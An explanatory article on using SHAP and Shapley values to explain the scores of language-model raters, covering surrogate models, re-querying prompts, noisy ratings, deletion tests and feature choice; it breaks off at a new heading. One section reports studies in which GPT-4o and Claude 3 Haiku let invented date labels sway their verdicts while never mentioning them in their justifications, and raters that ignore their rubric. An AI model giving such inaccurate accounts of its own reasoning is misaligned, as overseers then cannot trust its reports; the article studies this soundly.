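# Explaining a language model's ratings with SHAP, and the limits of feature importance for black-box raters

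## Language-model raters, Shapley values and SHAP

A language-model rater is a large language model that receives a piece of work and grading instructions, and returns a score or a preference. Researchers have tried such raters on student answers, classroom transcripts, chatbot replies and health advice. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides a model's output among the features of its input, and it has become a common way to investigate which features of a text drive the ratings. A feature here is a measured property that a reader can understand, such as the length of an answer or the number of sources it cites.

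Using a language model to rate responses is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge", though "rater" is a handier word because it also covers people. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common formats. In pointwise scoring, the rater gives one response a number, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it chooses the better of two responses. In reference-guided scoring, it scores a response against a reference answer included in the prompt. Some raters are told to reason step by step before scoring, and others are told not to. A pointwise prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) lists helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, then calls for a single integer from 0 to 100 "with no explanation". That integer doesn't show how much each quality counted, or whether something else affected the score.

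Language-model raters are cheaper and faster than people. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a finding that strong models agree with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat tasks. It also notes that the order of two responses can affect the verdict and that models tend to favour text they wrote themselves. Consistent ratings do not guarantee agreement with people, since one pair of small models gave highly repeatable ratings that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (Hemenway and Wolfe, 2026) points out that even when a scorer closely matches human scores, people may not know which observable qualities of the writing are associated with its predictions.

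Most people who want to explain a rating have only black-box access to the rater. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines this as the ability to design inputs, query the system and analyse the outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations (the numbers a network computes on its way to an output) and the gradients (how the output would shift with small changes inside the network). Grey-box access is between the two and might include the probabilities from which the model samples its words.

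*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) stresses that an auditor with black-box access can still test inputs of their own choosing, including situations that have never come up in use. For example, they can delete the citations from an essay and have the rater score it again. But they cannot trace the computation that led to the score, or check the training data for similar essays. Often they cannot even learn how close the rater was to giving a different score. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a post in the machine learning newsletter Mindful Modeler, notes that GPT-5 and Claude return no log probabilities, so an outsider notices a change only when the most likely output changes. If a rater always returns its most likely score, an edit could raise the probability of a 7 from 60% to 90% without changing the returned score.

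### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley published the Shapley value in 1953. It comes from cooperative game theory and determines how much credit each player should get when a group earns something together. *Shapley values*, a university lecture by Covert and Lee (2022), uses the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up.

Let $D$ be the set of all players and $d$ their number. For any subset $S$, which game theorists call a coalition, let $v(S)$ be what that coalition earns alone. The Shapley value of player $i$ is

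$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-1-|S|)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is player $i$'s marginal contribution to the coalition $S$, which is what $S$ earns with $i$ minus what it earns without $i$. The fraction weights this contribution by the probability that, if the players enter a room one at a time in random order, $i$ finds exactly the members of $S$ already there. Of the $d!$ possible orders, $|S|!\,(d-1-|S|)!$ have the members of $S$ entering first, then $i$, then everybody else. The whole sum is therefore $i$'s average marginal contribution over all orders.

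Why this average and not some other? Shapley showed that it is the only rule that satisfies four conditions:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to the difference between what everyone earns together and what the empty coalition earns.
- Symmetry: two players who would add the same amount to every coalition get the same credit.
- The null-player rule: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
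- Linearity: if two games are combined, the credits combine in the same way. Suppose an essay's final mark is the average of two raters' scores. A feature's credit for the final mark is then the average of its credits under each rater.

In Shapley's original theory, the empty coalition earns zero. But Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) observe in *llmSHAP* that an empty string is still a valid input to a language model and produces some output, so they measure credit relative to that output.

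Shapley values can be computed by hand in a small case. Suppose a rater gives a short answer 2.0 without citations and 3.0 with them, and a long answer 2.5 without citations and 4.0 with them. The players are length and citations, which can be added in two orders.

| Order of adding | Length adds | Citations add |
|---|---|---|
| Length, then citations | 2.5 − 2.0 = 0.5 | 4.0 − 2.5 = 1.5 |
| Citations, then length | 4.0 − 3.0 = 1.0 | 3.0 − 2.0 = 1.0 |
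| Average | 0.75 | 1.25 |

Length gets 0.75 and citations get 1.25, which together make up the rise of 2.0 from the bottom score to the top one.

Length alone is worth 0.5 and citations alone are worth 1.0, which makes 1.5. The remaining 0.5 appears only when the answer has both. The Shapley value splits that bonus equally, adding 0.25 to each feature, so length gets 0.75 and citations get 1.25.

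Simpler rules get the total wrong. The obvious one is to remove each feature from the finished answer and record how much the rating drops. Removing length lowers the rating by 1.0 and removing citations lowers it by 1.5, so the credits add up to 2.5 for a rise of only 2.0, because the rule counts the bonus twice. Naudot and colleagues prove the general point with a more extreme case, in which two features add 1 together but nothing separately, and the removal rule gives each of them full credit.

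The equal split is a convention, and nothing in the four ratings shows that half the bonus belongs to length. The split also hides whether a rater gives a bonus at all. A second rater might give the same four answers 2.0, 2.75, 3.25 and 4.0, adding 0.75 for length and 1.25 for citations regardless of what else the answer contains. This rater gives no bonus, but its Shapley values are the same as the first rater's. A reader who sees only the attributions (the shares of a rating credited to each feature) cannot tell the two raters apart, although they rate a long answer without citations differently.

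### From players to features

To carry the idea over to machine learning, one treats the features as players and the model's prediction as the payoff. Štrumbelj and Kononenko took this step in papers of 2010 and 2014, according to *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, but wide use came only after 2017. In that year Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP and showed that six existing explanation methods shared one form. Each method writes a single prediction as a sum:

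$$f(x)=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i .$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's prediction for item $x$, and $\phi_0$ is the base value, the average prediction one would guess without knowing any of the item's features. Each $\phi_i$ is how much feature $i$ raises or lowers the prediction from that base. Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values meet three requirements. First, the base value and the attributions must sum to the prediction. Second, an absent feature must get an attribution of zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its attribution must not fall.

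SHAP explains only the payoff that the analyst chooses. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of language models scoring students' responses, applied SHAP to a model that predicted agreement between raters from 33 properties of the experimental set-up, such as the size of the language model and the length of the prompt. This can show which set-ups are associated with good agreement, but not which features of a student's response earn points.

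A model that takes 61 numbers as input cannot run on 60, so SHAP simulates removing a feature by averaging over the values it might take. To find what the model predicts from length alone, SHAP holds the answer's length at its actual value, say 800 words, varies all the other features over their plausible values, and averages the predictions. In Lundberg and Lee's definition, which values are plausible depends on the features already known, so the citation counts should be those expected in 800-word answers.

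Those conditional distributions are hard to estimate, so a common shortcut draws the missing values from the whole dataset, as though the features were independent. Covert and Lee warn that this can produce impossible cases, such as a male housewife. The equivalent for a rater would be a 40-word answer with a dozen citations. The model will return a number for it, even though it was never fitted to any answer like that. Averaging over citation counts inside a model also changes no text, so it is different from deleting citations from an essay and asking for a new rating.

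For a linear model that treats the features as independent, a feature's attribution is its weight times the difference between its value and the average. If each extra word adds 0.002 points and the average answer has 300 words, a 500-word answer gets +0.4 for length and a 200-word answer gets −0.2. An attribution always compares the item with a background, so the −0.2 is not an absolute penalty for being short. Against a background with a different average length, the same answer would get a different number.

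Shapley values are harder to calculate for more complicated models. The number of coalitions doubles with every added feature, and Covert and Lee put the practical limit for exact calculation by the general formula at about 20 features. Beyond that, one can average over a sample of the orders or use Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method, which recovers the Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs on many coalitions. Models built from decision trees have a faster algorithm of their own.

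### From one rating to many

So far each attribution concerns a single item, which is why people call it local. To describe a rater's general habits, analysts run SHAP on every item in a collection and summarise. LMU's *Global SHAP*, a set of lecture slides from the university in Munich, arranges the results as a matrix with one row per item and one column per feature. The global importance of feature $j$ over $n$ items is the average size of the entries in its column, ignoring their signs:

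$$I_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left|\phi_j^{(k)}\right| .$$

Global importance is measured in the units of the rating. A global importance of 0.3 for length means that length moves the predicted rating by an average of 0.3 points in either direction, so it doesn't show whether longer is better. If length raises half the predicted ratings by 0.3 and lowers the other half by 0.3, its effects average to zero, but its global importance is still 0.3.

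Averaging absolute attributions hides how a feature's effect is spread across ratings, as well as its direction. A feature that moves every rating by 0.2 points has the same global importance, 0.2, as one that moves one rating in ten by 2.0 points and leaves the rest alone. Yet the second feature matters a great deal to the one student in ten whose rating it moves. *Summarize with Caution* (2022) examines the ranking of features by mean absolute attribution and warns that relying on averages may do particular harm when the analysis is meant to check for fairness. A ranking is a reasonable first look, but the local attributions need to be examined too.

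### Applying SHAP to a closed rater

One way to apply SHAP to a closed rater is to query it again with parts of the prompt removed. The players are then words, sentences or sections, and the payoff is the new rating. According to Mindful Modeler, each explanation takes at least a couple of hundred calls. If the rater's output varies between calls, the attributions may no longer sum to the difference between the full prompt's rating and the baseline rating.

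The other way is to measure features on many rated items, fit a surrogate (a simpler model that predicts the ratings from those features) and run SHAP on the surrogate. Hemenway and Wolfe did this with 61 features for models that score school essays. On essays not used in the fitting, their surrogates reproduced 81% to 95% of the variation in scores, a measure of the surrogates' fidelity.

### Predicting, responding and giving a reason

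If citations rank as the most important feature, saying that the rater "cares about citations" can mean any of three things, each of which needs its own evidence.

Saying that citations matter to a rating can mean that they predict it, so that knowing how many an answer has helps one guess its rating. A surrogate with SHAP can establish this. Hemenway and Wolfe claim no more than this, writing that a surrogate "explains the behavior it can reproduce" and does not reveal the original model's reasoning.

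Calling citation count important can mean that the rater responds to citations, so that adding or removing them, and changing nothing else, changes the rating. But citation count can predict the rating even if the rater doesn't respond to citations. Answers with many citations may also be better argued, and the rater may be responding to the argument, in which case the citation count is only a proxy.

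It can also mean that if the model were prompted to explain a rating, its answer would name citations as the reason. The evidence is then the model's written explanation, which may have little to do with what affects its ratings.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, clearly separated the second meaning from the third. They gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, pairs of responses to compare, with invented labels such as a date of 1950 for one response and 2025 for the other. Then they swapped the labels without changing the responses. On factual questions, GPT-4o picked the first response 30 percentage points more often when it carried the newer date. On creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku did so 71 points more often. Neither model mentioned the dates in any of its written justifications. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 mentioned them in about half of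 their justifications on factual questions, but the dates still affected their choices.

These models responded to something they did not give as a reason. Here too, the first meaning differs from the other two. Ordinary essays and answers have no such labels, and a feature that does not vary in the data cannot predict anything, however strongly the rater would react to it. A surrogate fitted to ordinary ratings would therefore never have found the effect.

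Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026) took a different approach to the third meaning in *From Scoring to Explanations*. They used transcripts of mathematics lessons, scored from 1 to 7 for the quality of the teacher's feedback. Nine language models each listed ten sentences as the most influential on the score, and the researchers compared these lists with the top ten that SHAP found for smaller models trained on the task. On average, the two lists shared only one or two sentences.

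The comparison is limited evidence against the language models' lists, because SHAP was explaining different models from the ones that wrote them. The trained models were also poor choices to explain, since the best of them had an average error of 0.96 points, no better than always guessing the same middling score. A fairer test in the same study deleted the listed sentences one by one and had the same language model score the transcript again. For the largest Qwen3 model, the score fell by an average of 0.039 points per deleted sentence, while deleting random sentences of similar length made almost no difference. For Mistral Small, the score fell by 0.003 points, barely more than for random sentences. So a language model's account of its reasons can match what affects its ratings, but whether it does seems to depend on the model.

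SHAP values are most easily mistaken for reasons when a language model turns them into prose. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested written explanations of this kind on forecasts of household electricity use, with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 in place of lay readers. Across 2,730 judgments, the explanations did not improve accuracy on any of the five tasks, but the models reported more confidence. A control experiment found that the added confidence came from the mere presence of extra text. Human readers might do better, but they would face the same difficulty with a rater, because "this answer lost points for thin sourcing" reads like the rater's own reason even when another model wrote it from a table of attributions.

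## Attributing a rating to parts of the prompt by querying the rater again

To attribute a rating to parts of the prompt, an analyst divides the text into units and chooses what will replace a missing unit. The analyst then collects new ratings for many combinations of units and, for each unit, averages how much adding it to a combination changes the rating.

Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, give the example of a text classifier that assigns a 56% probability that "The company is a leading AI lending marketplace" describes a technology company. The probability is 5% without the word "AI", 82% without "lending", and 24% without either. Adding "AI" raises the probability by 58 points when "lending" is absent and by 51 points when it is present, so "AI" gets the average, 54.5 points. "Lending" gets −22.5 points by the same calculation. The two add up to 32 points, the difference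 in probability between the full sentence and the sentence without either word.

### Dividing the prompt

The units can be words, sentences, facts in a structured description or items in a rubric. Smaller units locate an effect more precisely but require more calls to the rater. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for choosing units by hand. In one example, GPT-4o-mini decides whether to recommend a restaurant to a customer who dislikes raw meat. Attributions for whole sentences highlighted the one about the restaurant's steak tartare and the one about the customer's taste, but couldn't show whether it mattered that tartare was the only dish on offer. After the user split the sentences into phrases, the attributions showed that it did. The phrase-level attributions also predicted the effects of deleting and restoring text better, with a score of 0.96 instead of 0.77.

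The attribution also depends on how the analyst divides the text. Chen and Guo had GPT-5.2 score the risks that companies describe in their annual reports from 0 to 10, and treated all the text under one heading as a unit. Under Wells Fargo's own headings, credit risk got 2.16 points. They then regrouped the same text under standard headings, which moved some of the mortgage material into credit risk, and its attribution rose to 3.18 points. Both figures can be right because they cover different passages.

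The grading instructions should normally stay the same in every call, because if their words are also players, they receive some of the credit. Mohammadi (2024), in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, used four open-weight models as simulated shoppers and divided the credit among all the words of a prompt. The product attributes received less than half of it, and sometimes less than the instruction on how to answer. Changing the wording or formatting could shift the simulated choices as much as changing the price. Anyone who wants to know how the essay affects the rating should therefore keep the rest of the prompt identical, including the blank lines.

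### What to put in place of a missing part

An analyst can delete a unit, or replace it with neutral filler or other real content. The choice determines what the attribution means. For two banks, Chen and Guo deleted sections, so each attribution measures what a section adds to a report without it. For the shoe company Crocs, they replaced sections of the 2021 report with their 2020 versions. The section on the economy got −0.70 because the risks from COVID-19 had eased since 2020. A list of economic dangers would be unlikely to lower a risk score if it were compared with an empty text instead.

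In *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025) applied the method to survey answers. They had GPT-3.5 answer the Bank of England's household survey in the role of each respondent. The prompt described the person, gave recent inflation rates for food (17%), restaurants (9.8%), energy (88%) and everything else (5%), and ended with a question about how much prices had changed over the past year. They treated food and restaurants as one unit, which left three units and eight combinations of present and missing units, and they set the rate of a missing unit to zero.

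Food and restaurants raised the average answer by 6.18 percentage points, energy by 2.79 and everything else by 1.76. Food and restaurants make up about 17% of the official price index, so at those rates they would add only about 2.4 points to inflation. GPT-3.5 gave them far too much weight, and the Bank's survey suggests that real households do too.

When the economists raised energy inflation alone and left the other rates low, the answer rose by 1.74 points, less than energy inflation's Shapley value of 2.79. High energy prices had more effect when food prices were also high. Testing one fact at a time would not have shown this.

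These three attributions add up to 10.73, but the study's table gives their total as 11.73, so at least one of the printed figures must be wrong. The table's total is 0.07 below the average answer of 11.80. This gap is expected, because Shapley values add up to the difference between the average answer and the reference answer, which was 0.07 when all the rates were zero. The economists instead take the gap as a sign of minor inconsistencies in GPT-3.5.

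Many of these prompts describe situations that the rater would not normally be given, such as an economy with 88% energy inflation and no inflation in anything else. GPT-3.5's answers also barely changed as the rate for "everything else" rose from zero to 2%, but above 2% they rose roughly in proportion to it. Using zero as the reference value therefore includes a range where the model behaved oddly.

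Essays have the same problem. The Shapley value gives equal weight to coalitions of every size, so on average the rater receives only about half of the essay. If the paragraph that defines a term is missing, later paragraphs may seem confused and lose marks. The defining paragraph then gets credit for making the others intelligible, as well as for its own content. The analyst also needs a numerical rating for the empty essay, because that rating enters every unit's attribution, but a rater might return the lowest score or no score at all.

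### Counting the calls

Each unit is either present or absent, so 10 units make 1,024 subsets and 20 units make 1,048,576. An analyst who stores and reuses each rating needs only one call per subset. Naudot and colleagues note that a program that applies the formula to each unit in turn, without storing ratings, makes about $n\,2^n$ calls for $n$ units. For 10 units, that is about 10,240 calls.

With 20 units, the analyst has to sample random orders of the units. For each order, the analyst asks for a rating of the empty prompt, then adds the units one at a time and asks for a new rating after each addition. Each order requires 21 prompts, so 50 orders need about 1,050 calls, not counting repeated queries. A unit's average contribution over these orders estimates its Shapley value, and the error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders. If a unit's contribution varies between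 orders with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, 50 orders give a standard error of about 0.07.

Kernel SHAP samples subsets instead of orders. Boyle and colleagues report that the standard software uses up to $2n+2{,}048$ subsets for $n$ units. Their tool requests ten responses for each subset, which would take up to 20,880 calls for 20 units, so in interactive use it samples fewer subsets to keep the wait reasonable.

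Some methods that need less computation give up part of the advantage of Shapley values. *TokenSHAP* (2024), an early method for prompts, measures a word's importance by taking the average result for sampled prompts that contain the word and subtracting the average for those that don't. This is easy to compute but lacks the Shapley formula's weights. The result it averages is each reply's similarity to the original reply, so a word that raises a rating and a word that lowers it can look equally important. With a rater, the analyst can use the rating instead of similarity.

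Naudot and colleagues propose a sliding window, which removes different combinations of a few neighbouring units at a time and keeps the rest of the prompt in place. With 20 units and windows of three, this takes at most 144 calls, and no prompt is missing more than three units. However, the attributions may not add up to the right total, and two units that play the same role can get different credit. In a test where GPT-4.1-mini named a disease from a list of symptoms, windows of three matched the full Shapley values more consistently than removing one symptom at a time.

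### Ratings that change between calls

Language models usually pick each word at random from the likely candidates, and a setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. The same essay can therefore get a 6 on one call and a 7 on the next.

Naudot and colleagues show that this can break efficiency, the condition that the credits add up to the total. The earlier rater gave a short answer 2.0 without citations and 3.0 with them, and a long answer 2.5 without citations and 4.0 with them. The rating for the long answer without citations is used twice. It raises the credit for length, as the rating after length is added first, and lowers the credit for citations, as the rating before they are added second. If the same number is used both times, it cancels out of the total. But if the program queries the rater twice and gets 2.5 for the length calculation and 2.9 for the citations calculation,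 length still gets 0.75 but citations get 1.05. The credits then add up to 1.80, although the rating rose by 2.0.

Naudot and colleagues prove that storing one answer for each subset and using it in both places restores efficiency. This also reduces the number of calls, but it doesn't reduce the noise. If the stored rating is 2.5, length gets 0.75 and citations get 1.25, but if it is 2.9, they get 0.95 and 1.05. Both pairs add up to 2.0, so a correct total is not evidence that the shares are right.

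Naudot and colleagues point out that repeating the ratings reduces noise in the attributions but does not by itself restore the sum. An analyst can do both by rating each subset several times, storing the average and using it wherever that subset appears.

How many repeats are enough depends on the rater:

- In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate at which GPT-4o-mini's verdicts flipped between identical calls from 13.3% to 2.8%. For GPT-4.1-mini the rate fell only from 13.9% to 7.9%.
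- *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, traced between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeats to the sampling temperature, depending on the model. One model became fully repeatable at temperature 0.
- *Rating Roulette* (2025) had models rate the same items three times. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions, the most consistent model gave the same judgment all three times in only 61.3% of cases.
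- *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) found much steadier raters. With a scoring prompt from Khan Academy and a temperature of 1, the models' agreement with themselves ranged from 0.886 to 0.969, where 1 is perfect.

It makes sense to rate a few full and shortened prompts ten times each before settling on a budget.

Some prompts deserve more repeats than others. Suppose that all $2^n$ subsets have a stored rating, each with independent random error of standard deviation $\sigma$. The variance of one unit's attribution is then

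$$\operatorname{Var}(\phi_i)=\frac{2\sigma^2}{n^2}\sum_{s=0}^{n-1}\binom{n-1}{s}^{-1}.$$

For 10 units, this gives a standard deviation of about $0.22\sigma$. About 86% of the variance comes from four prompts: the empty one, the full one, the one with only this unit, and the one with every unit except this one. Across all 10 units there are only 22 such prompts, so repeating them makes the result more stable with few extra queries.

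Chen and Guo measured the noise directly by running their whole calculation 30 times. For each heading, they recorded how far its rank in a single run was, on average, from its rank in the averaged results. These are their figures for Silicon Valley Bank's 2022 report, which GPT-5.2 scored at 10.0:

| Risk heading | Mean attribution | 95% interval | Average shift in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 4.04 | 3.92 to 4.15 | 0.00 |
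| Market and liquidity | 2.75 | 2.65 to 2.85 | 0.00 |
| Operational | 1.02 | 0.94 to 1.10 | 0.97 |
| Legal, compliance and regulatory | 1.01 | 0.93 to 1.08 | 0.67 |
| Strategic, reputational and other | 0.96 | 0.89 to 1.03 | 1.03 |
| General | 0.22 | 0.20 to 0.25 | 0.00 |

The top two headings and the last one kept their places in every run. The middle three, which are within 0.06 points of each other, swapped places between runs, so a report that operational risk "ranks third" would mean very little. The intervals are narrow, but they cover only the randomness of the rater, not the choice of headings, which can move an attribution by a whole point, as the Wells Fargo example showed.

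The bank collapsed in March 2023, and Chen and Guo seem too generous in treating the large shares for credit, market and liquidity risk as a sign that the method works. Wells Fargo, which did not collapse, also scored 10.0, the top of the scale. Once a few headings have raised the score to the maximum, the others can't add to it, however serious the risks they describe. GPT-5.2 may also have recognised the bank, since it was released well after the collapse.

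### Deletion tests

A deletion test checks a ranking of units by removing them from the top down and getting a new rating after each removal. If the ranking is good, the rating should change faster than when low-ranked or random units are removed. An insertion test starts from an empty text and adds the top units first. Boyle and colleagues plot the change against the percentage of words removed, because long units would otherwise have an unfair advantage.

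Chen and Guo found that removing the top-ranked headings changed the risk scores more than removing the bottom-ranked ones. This only weakly confirms the ranking, because the test largely repeats the ratings of shortened reports that the Shapley calculation had already used. A deletion test is stronger evidence when the ranking comes from another source, such as a different model or the rater's own account of its reasons.

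Bueno and colleagues ran tests of that kind using 1,230 fifteen-minute segments of mathematics lessons. They used SHAP to produce lists for the eight small models they had trained, while the large models wrote their own lists. SHAP treated each sentence's numerical representation as a feature.

When the researchers deleted the top ten SHAP sentences one by one, the score of the most sensitive small model, BERT large, fell by an average of 0.033 points per sentence, against 0.008 for random sentences. Averaged over all the models, the fall was 0.018 points for the small models with their SHAP lists and 0.017 for the large models with their own lists. Bueno and colleagues conclude that SHAP is the more faithful method, though these averages alone show almost no difference between the two.

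Their other argument is about whether the important sentences transfer between models. They took three small models and three large ones, and deleted the sentences that the other kind had ranked highest. Deleting the large models' choices moved the small models' scores much less than deleting the SHAP choices did, which is hardly surprising, since the SHAP values described those same small models. In the other direction, deleting the single top SHAP sentence often shifted a large model's score, though further deletions added little. So a sentence that matters to one model can also matter to a very different one.

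All these effects are small. Ten deletions at 0.018 points each add up to less than a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale. One reason may be that a segment can have more than 200 sentences, so deleting ten leaves most of the lesson intact. Another is that the averages include both positive and negative changes, so sentences that lower the score cancel out sentences that raise it. Bueno and colleagues also warn that deletion breaks up the conversation. A teacher's follow-up question may make no sense once the pupil's answer is deleted.

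### Checklist items as players

With a checklist, the analyst can get exact Shapley values without querying the rater again. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied checklists in which the rater answers each check yes or no, and a single no fails the whole report. The players are the checks, and a coalition is a shorter checklist. The rater has already answered every check, so the analyst can work out the verdict of any shorter checklist from those answers.

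Let $F$ be the set of checks that a report failed. The Shapley value of check $j$ is then

$$\phi_j=\begin{cases}1/|F| & \text{if } j\in F,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the checks are added in random order, the verdict changes from pass to fail at the first failed check. Each failed check is equally likely to be first, so if a report fails three checks, each of those three gets a third of the responsibility.

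This assumes that the answer to one check doesn't depend on which other checks are on the list. Asgari and colleagues tested this by placing the same checks in shorter and longer lists, which changed between 2.1% and 3.5% of the answers. Rerunning the same list changed up to 3.2%, so the assumption looks safe, at least for the Claude models they used.

Adding up the shares over reports of known quality shows which checks are worth keeping. A check's share counts in its favor when it helps to fail a flawed report and against it when it helps to fail a correct one. Of the researchers' 108 security reports, 36 were correct. A checklist written by Claude Opus failed 34 of those 36, mostly because it required things that weren't part of the task, such as advice on fixing the problem.

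When models revised the checklists, they often made them worse. Across 12 series of revisions, the models deleted 186 checks. Of these, 78 had each been the only check to catch a particular flawed report, and only 2 had been at fault.

A check with no credit may still be useful, because the test reports may not contain the flaw it is meant to catch. Two checks that always fail together share their credit, so one can safely delete either but not both. The attribution can show that a report failed for lack of evidence, but not which sentence led the rater to answer no. If a rubric adds up points instead, each item's Shapley value is the points it contributes, so there is nothing to calculate.

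### Choosing between new queries and a surrogate

Querying again has a great advantage over using a surrogate because it intervenes on the real rater. If an analyst removes a passage and the rating drops by more than the noise, the rater has responded to the change. The method can also reveal responses to features that hardly vary in ordinary data, such as the invented date labels that affected GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku.

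The main drawback is the number of calls to the rater. At 1,050 calls per essay, 500 essays would take 525,000 calls, while a surrogate can use the 500 ratings that already exist. Naudot and colleagues add that the method is less practical with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

Using passages as units also limits what the attribution can show. Deleting a paragraph removes its argument, its citations and its length, so the attribution combines their effects. A confident tone may run through the whole essay, so deleting any one passage would not remove it. Averaging the fourth sentence's attribution over 500 essays is not useful either, because those sentences share only their position.

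Structured descriptions avoid much of this. If every loan application lists income, debts and employment in the same fields, each field is both a passage to replace and a property to compare across applicants. Querying the rater again is then the better choice if the budget allows it. For essays and chatbot answers, answering questions about tone or length requires measuring those properties across many texts.

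## Choosing and measuring the features

To explain a rater through a surrogate, an analyst first turns every rated text into a row of numbers, one for each feature. SHAP can credit only those features. If a rater rewards good evidence but the analyst has measured only length and grammar, the attributions must still add up to the surrogate's prediction, so length gets the credit if well-evidenced essays tend to be long. The output wouldn't show that a feature was missing. Good fidelity doesn't rule out a missing feature, because length may closely track evidence, though poor fidelity might hint at one.

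### Counts and formulas

The simplest features are counts of things like words, citations, bullet points and punctuation marks. They take almost no compute, give the same result every time and are easy to check. *Context is Enough* (2025), a study of essays, uses the number of words, nouns and long words, among other features.

The feature list should include counts, such as word count, even if nobody thinks they should affect the ratings. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) predicted the labels in five public datasets using only the surface form of the responses. They got 55% to 67% of the labels right, including 67.4% of the human votes on MT-Bench. If the list has no counts, a feature such as "depth" could get credit for predictions that word count would have made equally well.

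Other features come from formulas. Readability formulas typically combine sentence length and word length, and a simple measure of cohesion is the share of words that neighbouring sentences have in common. These are as repeatable as counts, but they are less direct measures of the quality that interests the analyst. *The Crutch or the Ceiling?* (2026), a study of English learners who write with AI, points out that a sentence can score as readable and still make no sense.

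### Scores from people or language models

No formula measures whether an argument is convincing, so analysts often have people or a language model score such qualities. In *LLM-based feature generation from text for interpretable machine learning*, Balek, Sýkora and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 label scientific abstracts as low, medium or high in rigor and novelty. They chose those features themselves, but in a second version GPT-4o proposed them after reading 40 examples.

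Barlier and Skrlj (2026), in *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction*, used a different model for each of the two jobs. GPT-5.4 defined each feature and listed its few permitted values, and the much cheaper GPT-4.1-nano picked a value for every text. One feature for book reviews was how closely the reviewer seemed to have inspected the book, with five values from a glance to a systematic inspection. A person can check such labels by reading a few reviews. Both studies predicted outcomes such as citations and helpful votes, but the same kinds of feature could be used in a surrogate model of a rater.

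A score may not measure the quality it is named after. HelpSteer2, a public dataset of scored chatbot responses, has a "correctness" score whose instructions call for a fact check. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that this score had a correlation of 0.94 with overall helpfulness across 90 responses. If an analyst used it to explain helpfulness ratings, correctness would look decisive even if nobody had checked any facts.

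### When the rater scores its own features

The problem is worse if the same model gives both the feature scores and the overall rating. Suppose a model gives an essay 8 out of 10 overall and 8 for each of clarity, evidence and organisation. The high rating may be due to the essay's clarity, or a favourable overall assessment may have raised every score, including the one for clarity. In the second case, the feature scores restate the overall rating, so using them to explain it is circular. The surrogate would have high fidelity in both cases, so fidelity cannot reveal this circularity.

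A halo effect occurs when a rater's general impression influences its scores for separate qualities. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) found signs consistent with a halo effect in language models' ratings of second-language writing. When asked only for an overall score, models gave one that correlated strongly with reference scores for individual qualities, in some cases more strongly than the model's own score for that quality.

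High correlations don't prove a halo effect, though, because good writers tend to be good at several things. *LLM Judges as Raters* used a statistical model to remove the variation in scores that essay quality and rater severity could explain, then correlated what remained. For 12 models that scored 977 Brazilian essays on five qualities, the correlations ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 before this step and from 0.15 to 0.49 after it.

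Human scores can also contain halo. In a follow-up test on two sets of English essays, no model showed more of it than the worse of two trained people. Asking about each quality in a separate call helped more, cutting the median halo of six cheaper models from 0.31 to 0.16.

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extreme case in Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult chatbot questions. A language model compares each answer with one from a baseline model. For each comparison, each of four models judged correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict in the same response. Averaged over the four raters, most pairs of qualities had a rank correlation above 0.93. Such a high correlation is hard to believe for completeness and conciseness, since adding information to an answer usually makes it longer.

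Feuer and colleagues then tried to predict each verdict from the five scores using two regressions, one linear and one that also allowed for curves and interactions. The better of the two left 26.2% of the variation unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and 44.6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, it left 70.8% unexplained when the model wrote out its reasoning and up to 90.5% when it didn't. The researchers conclude that many raters do not apply the rubric they receive.

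The prompt may have contributed to these problems. Raters were instructed to decide how much each quality should count for the task at hand, so a rater that followed the prompt would appear inconsistent in a regression with one fixed set of weights. Some of the overlap between qualities was also in the prompt, which defined correctness to include following instructions about style and described short answers as typically scoring higher on both correctness and conciseness.

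Changing weights cannot explain everything, because if five scores rise and fall together, almost any weighting gives the same verdict. If DeepSeek's scores were as closely correlated as the average, most of its verdict must have come from something outside the five scores, or from noise.

Either result is a problem for SHAP. If the features barely predict the verdict, there is little to attribute. If the features are nearly identical to one another, the surrogate can swap one for another without losing accuracy, which is a general problem with correlated features.

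### Changing who scores the features

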